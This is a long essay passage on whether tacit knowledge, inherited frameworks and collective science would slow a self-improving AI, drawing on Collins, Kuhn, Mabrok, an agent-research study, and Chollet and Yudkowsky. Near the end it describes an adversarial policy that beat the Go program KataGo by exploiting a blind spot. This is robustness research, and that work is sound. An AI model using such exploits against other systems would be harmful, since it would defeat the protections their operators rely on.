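A sceptic can use this to argue against an intelligence explosion. If much of the skill of research passes only between people who work together, a system that learns from text will not acquire it. The system might read every published paper and still choose poor problems, or trust results that an experienced researcher would doubt. Its progress would then be limited by how quickly people could supply the missing judgement.

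### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

The best-known evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The laser suited the study because it was small and fairly cheap, few laboratories were building one, and it either worked or didn't. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

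In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins reported that no scientist copied the laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned part of what they needed through personal contact, and nobody succeeded with only the help of a middleman who had not built one himself.

Collins explains in *Physics Today*'s Q&A what was missing from the journals. Their information was very good, but people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the laser's top electrode was then too long, so its inductance, or tendency to oppose changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could copy this arrangement without knowing why it mattered.

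A later case took much longer. Western physicists needed about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how well sapphire sustains a vibration, and Collins (2001) attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. The Russians had hung their sapphire from fine threads, and one of their papers mentioned a fatty film on the threads. According to an editorial in Nature, the Western group struggled with various lubricants for years before learning that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across his nose or behind his ear to grease it.

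The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that a community could also lose such knowledge. They studied nuclear weapons design, which they thought required judgement that designers learn from practice and experienced colleagues. If the work stopped for long enough, the last people with that judgement would retire, and the documents they left would not fully replace it. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this a possible "uninvention" of the weapons, though they accepted that someone could reinvent them.

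A trained AI model would not lose its skill this way, because a developer can store the weights and run the model again decades later. But a developer who trains a successor with a different design can't simply copy the old weights into it, so the successor has to learn the skill from examples or practice.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, which *The Relic Condition* (2026) summarises. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has seen a reason to do so. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community's practices, and no individual can fully write it down.

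The short wire in the laser was relational knowledge. Physicists now understand it and have described it in print, so a language model can learn it by reading. A machine might also infer relational knowledge from finished work. *The Relic Condition* argues that scholars' publications reveal much that the scholars never state as rules, such as how they define their terms and what evidence they accept as good enough. It describes bots that reconstruct a scholar's way of reasoning from those publications, but says the bots recover mainly relational knowledge.

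A machine could acquire bodily knowledge by practising with a body of its own. Collins thinks the physics of cycling can be fully explained, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use the rules. A fast enough computer might not have this problem. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects his explanation. It argues that expert systems, programs in which engineers tried for decades to encode experts' knowledge as rules, failed because separate if-then rules can't capture skills in which many quantities vary continuously together. If so, the obstacle is in writing rules, which a network that learns from examples doesn't need. On either view, people's inability to state a skill is no reason to think that a machine can't have it.

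Collective knowledge is the hardest kind for a machine to acquire, because it changes with the community and people learn it by taking part in that community. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, argue that scientists rely on tacit knowledge even to agree on whether one experiment has successfully repeated another. A machine could read the reports of both experiments and still not know which differences between them the field considers important.

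### What language models can't overhear

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) applies these ideas most directly to current AI. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists judge new work using knowledge that forms in conversations within small groups of experts, and that language models can't access this knowledge. Models learn from writing, and almost nothing has been written about an idea when it is new.

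Their main example is a paper that criticised the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. Collins sent it to a small group of physicists in the field and asked whether they would follow it up. One called it "professionally done", with clear figures and mostly explained equations, but they all chose to ignore it. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins compiled eight reasons for this. Some concerned the paper's style and its resemblance to older attacks on relativity. The physicists had also never heard of the author or the journal, the author had little record of achievement, and the paper and the journal cited the same few people.

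About half of these reasons leave written traces that a program can look up, such as an author's record, a journal's reputation or a pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar standards from written sources alone. They reply that physicists would not trust a statistical measure to replace their judgement, because it would also exclude every radical new idea. But the physicists took the same risk. One mentioned the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein" and still did not read further.

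Collins and Thorne also argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down more answers. They tested this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car. The host then opens another box, which contains a goat, and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. In April 2025 they asked 20 models what the contestant should do if the game took place after an apocalypse. All 20 recommended swapping. The ten people who answered the same question all considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

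This evidence is weaker than it looks. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four, including a bare "yes", which was the answer the models gave. The question also didn't say what the contestant wanted. Their paper also reports a result that goes against them. ChatGPT once failed a version of the puzzle with glass doors but later got it right, presumably because people had discussed it online. Collins then invented a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne say that how it did this "remains a puzzle".

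They also allow that models could one day learn from speech, perhaps by being placed in a community of physicists, as Collins placed himself for 45 years. Like Collins, the model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They think learning from uncontrolled conversation would be dangerous, because nobody would filter what the model picked up.

An AI company can already get around part of this problem. Collins and Thorne treat emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of conversation, and AI researchers write many of them. Anthropic used its Slack messages to measure how much of its research Claude led, so a model can process at least some of the company's internal discussion. Models don't have access to a physicist's remark over lunch, but a company that wanted its models to learn from such discussion could record more of it.

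### Can a neural network hold tacit knowledge?

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it has an internal structure that causes it to behave according to the rule but doesn't store the rule as a readable statement.

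He set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have a meaning. Inputs that share a meaning must go through a common internal mechanism. For example, the same mechanism must handle every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. The inputs must also share some property that activates this mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two representations share no identical property. Budding replies that identity is too strict a requirement. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

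Her evidence for such a mechanism is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a small part of the language model GPT-J. After they changed the city it gave for the Eiffel Tower, the model also gave the new city when questions were worded differently, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one answer.

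Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to other wordings, and they sometimes changed unrelated facts. Another group found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well, so the experiment may not have located the mechanism. GPT-J is also an early model.

Even if Budding is right, she and Collins are discussing different things. Her argument shows how a model might know the location of the Eiffel Tower, which is in countless books, without having a written rule for it. It does not show that a model has picked up what gravitational-wave physicists say to one another. Her argument refutes the claim that neural networks are inherently unable to have tacit knowledge, but it does not explain where they would get it.

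*The TEA Set* had made a stronger claim about learning. Collins pointed out that anyone who can do algebra knows that x means the same in chalk as in print, and that it may stand for a different number in the next problem. A list of such rules would grow until it resembled a list of every past use of x, which he thought would be no guide to future uses. Language models are good evidence against that last claim, because they learn from what is in effect a very long list of past uses and can use x correctly in equations nobody has written before.

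Polanyi also thought that tacit knowledge guides discovery, because researchers must have some sense of what they are looking for before they find it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that a search needs only a way to generate candidates and a test that recognises a solution, with rules of thumb to guide it. Chuma and colleagues think later systems support half of this reply. In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and Lean checks them. The generator and the test are enough, but the guidance is in the network's weights, where nobody can state it. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test has moved the tacit part of the work into the machine instead of removing it. This is a disadvantage for people who want to understand the proofs, but the machine needs only the skill itself to improve itself.

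### Agents with unpublished research questions

Research on AI often has no exact test like Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents do without one by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

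Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate credits for experiments, and web access. The agents did the engineering without human help, apart from one software fault that the researchers had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired problems with rented chips and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

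The agents' judgement failed mainly after their first ideas ran into trouble. They tested those ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, then gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that there was no good detector of the kind it had looked for. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

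The agents also had plenty of warning. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer the researchers had supplied never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They gave the most serious faults about as much weight as the minor ones.

A sceptic could reasonably attribute some of these failures to a lack of tacit knowledge. The faults were stated in words, but the agents lacked a sense of how much each one mattered, which researchers learn partly by watching colleagues abandon bad projects. The agents also forgot instructions, exceeded the page limit and managed their time badly. These failures have a simpler explanation, because avoiding them doesn't require membership of a scientific community. The co-authors disagree about whether the main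 problem was creativity, judgement or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

The result is also limited because it covers only two papers and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw many of the same failures, although that agent did find a real set of changing data to work with. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

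Kirgis and colleagues suggest that training agents on the verdicts of AI reviewers might improve the agents' judgement. But they note that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything. The training will work only if AI reviewers can also tell when a paper is good.

For now, people can supply the judgement while machines do the engineering, but the pace of research then depends on how fast people can make decisions.

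### Advice for untrained hands

Another study tested whether language models could help beginners do practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, about half could use the internet and leading language models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet.

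The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, the completion of a set sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have given no benefit at all.

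These results are consistent with Collins's view that written advice is a poor substitute for bodily skill. They are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the trial measured how well people could use a model's advice. A robot could practise for itself, and once one robot had learned a task, its developer could copy the skill to others with similar bodies. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues call for further tests as models and their users improve.

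### What trial and error can recover

A system that lacks a piece of tacit knowledge may be able to rediscover it. Someone who kept changing the layout of the laser would eventually have shortened the wire, even without knowing why its length mattered. How long this takes depends on how many unwritten details have to be right, whether each one has a noticeable effect by itself, and how long each trial takes.

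Suppose a method has ten such details, each with two options. If getting any one right visibly improves the result, about ten trials are enough. If nothing works until all ten are right, finding the right combination among the 1,024 possible ones takes about 512 trials on average.

| Time per trial | Each detail shows its effect | All ten must be right at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 8.5 hours |
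| 1 day | 10 days | 1.4 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 43 years |

Running trials in parallel would shorten all these times. But the search succeeds only if the right option is on the list, and the physicists trying out lubricants had not thought of grease from a colleague's nose.

Much of AI research belongs in or near the top row of the table. Its tacit knowledge is mostly relational, such as which settings make training unstable or which improvements tend to vanish in larger models. Code and experiment logs record many of the failures that papers leave out, so a model inside the company can learn from them. The exception is knowledge about the largest training runs. Few people have it, and each trial can take months and occupy a large share of a company's chips.

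Collins and Thorne also argue that a system that learns from writing will always be behind, because even as people write down old tacit knowledge, research at the frontier keeps producing more. This is convincing as long as people do the frontier research. Once machines do most of it, they will gain the new knowledge first, and people will have to catch up.

Judgement about what is worth doing is harder to learn by trial and error, because it may take months to discover that a research question was badly chosen. Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Improving a benchmark score is close to this kind of work, but deciding that the benchmark no longer measures anything useful is not. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at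 comparable decisions.

Physical science has all of these problems, and its trials are slower and some of its skills depend on hands and particular materials. Delays there would not necessarily stop AI systems from improving their own software, but they would affect an explosion that depended on new hardware. Engineers in chip factories have to adjust many physical processes by experience, and if an AI system designed a radically new chip, a person or robot would still have to learn how to make it.

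## Would inherited frameworks confine a self-improving system?

A self-improving system would start with human concepts, methods and tests, which could limit what it looks for. Nobody has shown that this would prevent an intelligence explosion. People have discussed the question most in physics, where AI systems have not yet produced a new framework. But an explosion might not require one, and programs that learn without human examples have found methods that people had missed.

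### Kuhn and Lakatos

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a framework, which he called a paradigm. It includes theories, instruments and, above all, model problems whose solutions students learn to imitate. Researchers use it to decide which problems are worth working on, which methods to use and what counts as a solution. Kuhn called work inside a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. When a researcher fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues usually blame the researcher rather than the paradigm.

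Some results keep failing to fit the existing framework, and if enough of these anomalies seem serious, the field enters a crisis and may adopt a new one. No rule tells scientists when to switch. They can all value accuracy, simplicity and scope and still disagree about which theory has more of them. In Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, each planet moved on a small circle that moved around a larger one, and astronomers could add more circles to improve the predictions. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, the physicist Sara Imari Walker argues that Newton's theory replaced this model because it explained more, not because it predicted better.

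The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists could judge these choices more rationally than Kuhn's account suggested. He described science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a hard core of ideas that its members won't give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change instead. A programme is progressive while these changes lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating when they only explain away failures.

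When observations contradict a theory, it can be hard to tell at the time whether to keep the theory or replace it. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. He later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915, and Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that he did not have to adjust anything to get the right number. No rule could have shown Le Verrier beforehand that keeping Newton's theory would work for Uranus but fail for Mercury.

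### Why machines might be stuck

A sceptic could argue that inherited frameworks would confine a self-improving AI. A language model learns from text that people wrote within existing frameworks, and its developers then train it to score well on tests that reflect the same ideas of what a good answer is. The model gets better at solving puzzles within those frameworks, and its successors learn from its work and face similar tests. The sceptic concludes that improvement would level off when the system reaches the frameworks' limits, because a framework contains only so much to discover.

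Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* goes too far in claiming that language models can't produce text about breakthroughs that haven't happened yet. Jeannot reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought of applying to the problem, so it can't have copied the answer.

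In Walker's more careful version, current AI works only within the representations people give it. The Erdős result doesn't refute this. It was outstanding normal science in Kuhn's terms, because the model answered a question that a person had posed, and mathematicians could judge the answer by standards they already had.

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI finding new solutions and new laws, but put only a question mark where an example of a new framework would go. The missing example is limited evidence about what machines could do. As they point out, developers have recently concentrated on systems that predict well, such as the protein program AlphaFold, instead of systems that look for principles.

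They also argue that a program which only predicts can't have a Kuhnian crisis. It has no stated theory for a result to contradict, so when its predictions fail, its developers just retrain it. This seems right for AlphaFold, but less so for an AI system that does research by writing out hypotheses and testing them. Its hypotheses are as explicit as a person's, and an experiment can contradict them.

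The sceptic's point about tests has some support. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, physicists at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers marked wrong on physics benchmarks and found that the models had made real physics errors in only 12. The tests contained ambiguous definitions and wrong reference answers. A developer who rewarded a model for its score on those questions would teach it some of the test writers' mistakes. John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but he thinks interesting physics starts with something confusing that nobody has yet turned into a problem.

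### Science as a local optimum

Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to a walker who always goes downhill. Each place in the landscape is a possible framework, and its height is the framework's "explanatory cost", which combines how much the framework fails to predict, how hard it is to calculate with and how much it obscures. Scientists make small improvements until no small step takes them lower, but they may then be in a local optimum, a valley that is not the deepest one. To reach a deeper valley, they would first have to climb, which means working for a time with a worse framework.

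Mabrok thinks notation, institutions, politics and habits of thought keep scientists working within the frameworks they inherited. In 1878 William Clifford published a single algebra that covered much of what physicists now do with vectors, tensors and several other tools. It reduces Maxwell's four equations of electromagnetism to one. Clifford died young, and physicists adopted vector calculus, which is less general, because it was easier to teach. David Hestenes began reviving Clifford's algebra in the 1960s, but few physics students learn it even now.

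Mabrok thinks machines can escape the "bootstrap paradox", in which AI trained on people's writings seems bound to stay within those people's frameworks. The training text includes abandoned ideas such as Clifford's, which a machine could match with current problems, and records of failures that show where current frameworks work poorly. Machines can also manipulate symbols without relying on the meanings that lead mathematicians to familiar steps. People could ask them to rebuild physics from a different starting point, such as Leibniz's view of space instead of Newton's.

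His most important claim is that AI inherits the content of a framework but not the social forces that preserve it. A model has no career to protect and hasn't spent years mastering one method it would be reluctant to abandon.

This is only partly true. Although the model has no career, it learned from the writing of people who did. If physicists dropped an approach because it was unfashionable, they also wrote about it less often and less favorably, and a model that learns to predict their writing will pick up their preferences. AI companies also have a stake in their present methods. They have bought chips and hired staff to suit them, and a new approach has to compete with one on which they have spent billions. Mabrok accepts that AI could strengthen the hold of existing frameworks by making them more productive, and Jeannot also fears that minor results will multiply while new frameworks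 become rarer.

Machines can make more attempts than people, though. If a model suggests an unfashionable approach only once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of suggesting it at least once in 5,000. It is harder to recognise that the approach is promising and keep working on it while it still does worse than the established one. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned their early ideas too soon.

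The landscape is also speculative. Nobody can measure explanatory cost, so nobody can tell whether a deeper valley exists or how much deeper it is. Putting every framework on one scale also conflicts with Kuhn's view that the standards for judging rival frameworks partly depend on the framework. Mabrok takes the idea from machine learning, where poor local optima have turned out to be less of a problem than researchers once feared. Training large neural networks usually finds solutions about as good as any they know of. Mabrok makes a good case that science could have developed differently, but there may still be a great deal left to find in the valley where scientists are now.

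### Asking a machine for relativity

Jeannot suggests testing this directly by giving an AI system all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would instead set the cutoff at 1911 and ask for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system able to do this would be artificial general intelligence. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says that solving an existing conjecture isn't enough, because the machine must also come up with groundbreaking new ones.

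Hassabis's test is much harder. By 1905 physicists already had the equations that relate a moving observer's measurements to those of an observer at rest, but they treated the moving observer's time as a mathematical fiction. Einstein said it was simply time, and derived the equations from two principles. For general relativity he had to replace Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time, although almost no observation called for it.

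In the Google DeepMind paper *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing the assumptions from which Einstein derived general relativity. Machine-learning systems improve by reducing their errors, and Newton's theory left almost none to reduce. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. It might even have avoided the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to reject nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed them by two years. Einstein reached one of his assumptions by imagining an observer in free fall who no longer feels gravity, as The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains. Zahavy thinks a machine would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do something similar.

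Zahavy's argument overlooks how much a researcher can learn from a contradiction when a theory's predictions are good. By his own account, Einstein began looking for a new theory of gravity because Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, which clashed with the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find such a clash in the literature. The system would still have to choose new assumptions to resolve the clash, and he is right that this is a different skill. But his evidence that models can't have that skill comes mostly from one theory by one extraordinary physicist, and nearly every human scientist would fail the same comparison.

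Some developers have begun to train language models only on old text. AlphaNeural's *gpt1905 d34* describes one with 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It was trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1905. A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Both are small by current standards. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 375 times as many as were used for the 1905 model. If such a small model failed to find relativity, that would be weak evidence about what a large one could do.

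The published results for talkie show that a model takes on the outlook of its period. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers described a 2026 with steamships and iron railways, and called a second world war unlikely. These answers don't show whether the model could abandon that outlook given good reason.

A convincing pass would be hard to get anyway, because later knowledge leaks into old texts. A 1925 book may carry a preface from 1960, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Despite a filter, talkie's training text included information about Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. Its developers also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers in later training. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check of several historical models against 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models mostly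 kept to their cutoff dates, but the check couldn't rule out leaks. One leaked paragraph about Einstein might be enough to spoil the relativity test. The person asking the questions also knows the answer and may give it away through the choice of puzzles.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing models on recent discoveries that should not be in their training data. This would let researchers use a full-sized model, but they would have to wait for a discovery as important as relativity.

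Another approach is to hide what the model might recognise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter language model was given pairs of rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the facts. Guessing would be right half the time. Three pairs came from history, such as relativity against Lorentz's ether theory, and the experimenters made up the other two.

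| Case | With names | Names replaced, statistics kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% |

The model did well overall only when it could see the names. Relativity was the exception, because its characteristic square root is recognizable whatever the symbols are. This result is a reason not to treat a fluent account of a scientific revolution as evidence that a model could start one. But the test used only one fairly small model, with 12 attempts per case, and replacing the names also removed the physical meaning that a scientist would use to choose.

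### Does AI research need a new framework?

AI research has its own framework. The leading systems are mostly transformers that learn from huge amounts of text, and their developers compare them on shared benchmarks. If this approach can't produce machines far above the human level, the self-improvement loop will stall unless someone replaces the approach.

AI research has changed frameworks before. For decades most researchers tried to program intelligence as explicit rules, while a minority worked on neural networks, a research programme that often seemed to be degenerating. Image recognition used other established methods until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet entered a competition to label photographs from the ImageNet collection. AlexNet was wrong about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. Within a few years nearly everyone working on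 image recognition had switched to neural networks.

This counts against the sceptic's claim that human tests keep a system inside a human framework. The competition's organisers did not design it to favour neural networks, but because both sides agreed on the task, the results clearly showed that neural networks were better. Such a test would be less useful if the new framework changed which tasks were worth doing.

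AI researchers can also test a new framework sooner than physicists usually can. Astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to check whether starlight bends near the Sun as Einstein predicted. A small trial of a new network design may take only hours, but the design's advantage might not appear except at full scale.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. He thinks text contains too little information about the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes of data through the eyes, roughly as much as a large language model gets from its training text. He also argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one token after another. If each token has a probability e of introducing a mistake that the model can't undo, an answer of n tokens is correct with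 probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 1 in 1,000, this probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and less than 1 in 20,000 for 10,000 tokens. LeCun would instead build systems that learn a model of the world, largely from video, and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

The argument about errors now looks weak, because models can find and correct their own mistakes, especially when a program checks the work. At 500 tokens a page, LeCun's formula gives OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang-Mills text an even chance of being correct only if the models make about one permanent mistake per 800,000 tokens. More likely, they corrected mistakes along the way. The argument about data is harder to dismiss, though people born blind become fully intelligent without that visual data. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) also reports substantial gains by recent systems on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require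 the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule.

Defenders have a stronger reply. The loop could continue even if LeCun is right, because language models only have to be good enough at programming, mathematics and running experiments to help find a better kind of system, perhaps the kind LeCun wants. That doesn't require human-level intelligence in every respect. Chalmers gave McDermott a similar answer. But this reply depends on someone taking the step from one framework to the next, and the evidence that machines can do so is weaker than the evidence for their other abilities. If people have to take that step, its timing will depend on them, however quickly machines can test their proposals.

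The self-improvement loop may not need a new framework, because ordinary research within a good one can produce large gains. At the rates Tadepalli cites, METR's time horizon has grown tenfold every 13 to 23 months, while developers have kept the transformer, a design from 2017. An explosion could consist of many such improvements if this type of algorithm can be improved far enough. These gains are strong evidence against the claim that normal science must be slow, but they don't show how much further the algorithm can improve.

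It is also unclear what would count as leaving the framework. Rewarding models for solving checkable problems, in addition to training them to predict text, could be a new framework or an extension of the old one. Sceptics who decide only after a success can always call it normal science. Their claim that machines can't go beyond normal science is testable only if they specify in advance what machines won't be able to do.

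### Learning without human examples

The best evidence that machines can do without human concepts comes from the game of Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. One of its most effective moves was one it estimated a human would play only 1 time in 10,000. AlphaGo had begun by studying human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

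In Go, one program became stronger by not learning from people. DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero with a version of the program that had learned to imitate experts. The imitator was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later it more often played variants that they hadn't known.

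A machine can also check a mathematical proof without a human example. AlphaProof improved by attempting problems and keeping the proofs that Lean verified. It still relied on people for the definitions and most of the problems, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go.

People had already decided what counted as success for both programs. Some AI research also has a goal that people can define in advance, such as reaching a given score with less computing power, and there a machine can try methods that no person would consider. But a test of research ability will probably draw on human ideas of good research.

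A system that learns from itself can also develop blind spots of its own. KataGo, another Go program, became far stronger than any person mainly through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games. The opponent did not play Go well by normal standards. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human players could learn to win this way too. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting the weakness, and it took a separate program trained only to beat KataGo to expose it.

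## Could machines build research communities of their own?

A developer with one capable AI system can run thousands of copies of it, and the copies might form a research community. This is one reply to sceptics who argue that a machine can't outpace science because research is the work of whole communities. Groups of AI agents already divide up research and build on one another's results. Their main weakness is that they tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand agents provide far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. They also depend on people for chips, electricity, money and permission to run.

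### Does civilisation do the thinking?

Chollet made the best-known case for the collective view in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that people solve problems mostly with what civilisation gives them, such as language, books, tools and other people. A clever person raised in the jungle, he wrote, would be "but a hairless ape". He thought no individual could build an AI more intelligent than a human, and that if one is ever built, civilisation as a whole will build it over a long time. He expected that a superhuman AI would also be unable to build its successor alone. He also argued that civilisation was already improving itself at a roughly linear pace, and that better brains would not change that pace because something else would become the bottleneck.

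Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had pointed out that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that this is weak evidence about machines, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Similarly, he argued, nobody could have inferred from the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would never reach the Moon. He agreed that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but argued that getting enough might not slow it down much.

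He disputed the claim that only a civilisation can do certain things, citing AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to surpass everything people had learned about Go. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum. He thought people combine their intelligence inefficiently, partly because speech is slow.

He addressed bottlenecks by imagining AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, and who had computers but no new laboratory experiments. He argued that progress might speed up only 50-fold, but it would certainly speed up. He also said the growth of the world economy refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. He broadly accepted that recent science had progressed linearly, but blamed human bureaucracies for this.

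These replies show that Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, but they don't prove the opposite. Much research lacks the fixed rules and clear winners of Go and chess. The world economy has grown partly because the population has grown, which fits Chollet's view that large groups produce most progress.

In a related argument, the philosopher Karim Jebari and his co-author Joakim Lundborg distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems with tools and other artefacts (*The intelligence explosion revisited*, 2018). Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more between people than intelligence does. Jebari and Lundborg infer that if machines overtook people in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive.

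A wide range of techne among people means that machines would pass some people long before others, but the time they take to cross that range also depends on how fast they improve. If the best people had 1,000 times the techne of the least able, and machine techne grew tenfold a year, machines would cross the whole range in three years.

### Many copies of one researcher

The collective view can also support the explosion argument. Good compared his machine only with individuals, but a developer could try to match a whole community by running many copies of it. In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but accepted this point. He wrote that simulating even average people would speed up discovery if there were more of them and they ran faster.

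In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, J. Storrs Hall expects a self-improving AI to resemble the scientific community, only faster. It would make the discoveries people would have made anyway, but sooner. A scientist's IQ is fairly stable over a lifetime, and the average among scientists may even have fallen since Galileo's day because there are so many more of them. In Hall's account, the community's stock of knowledge improves itself, because each new instrument or method spreads and makes many scientists more productive.

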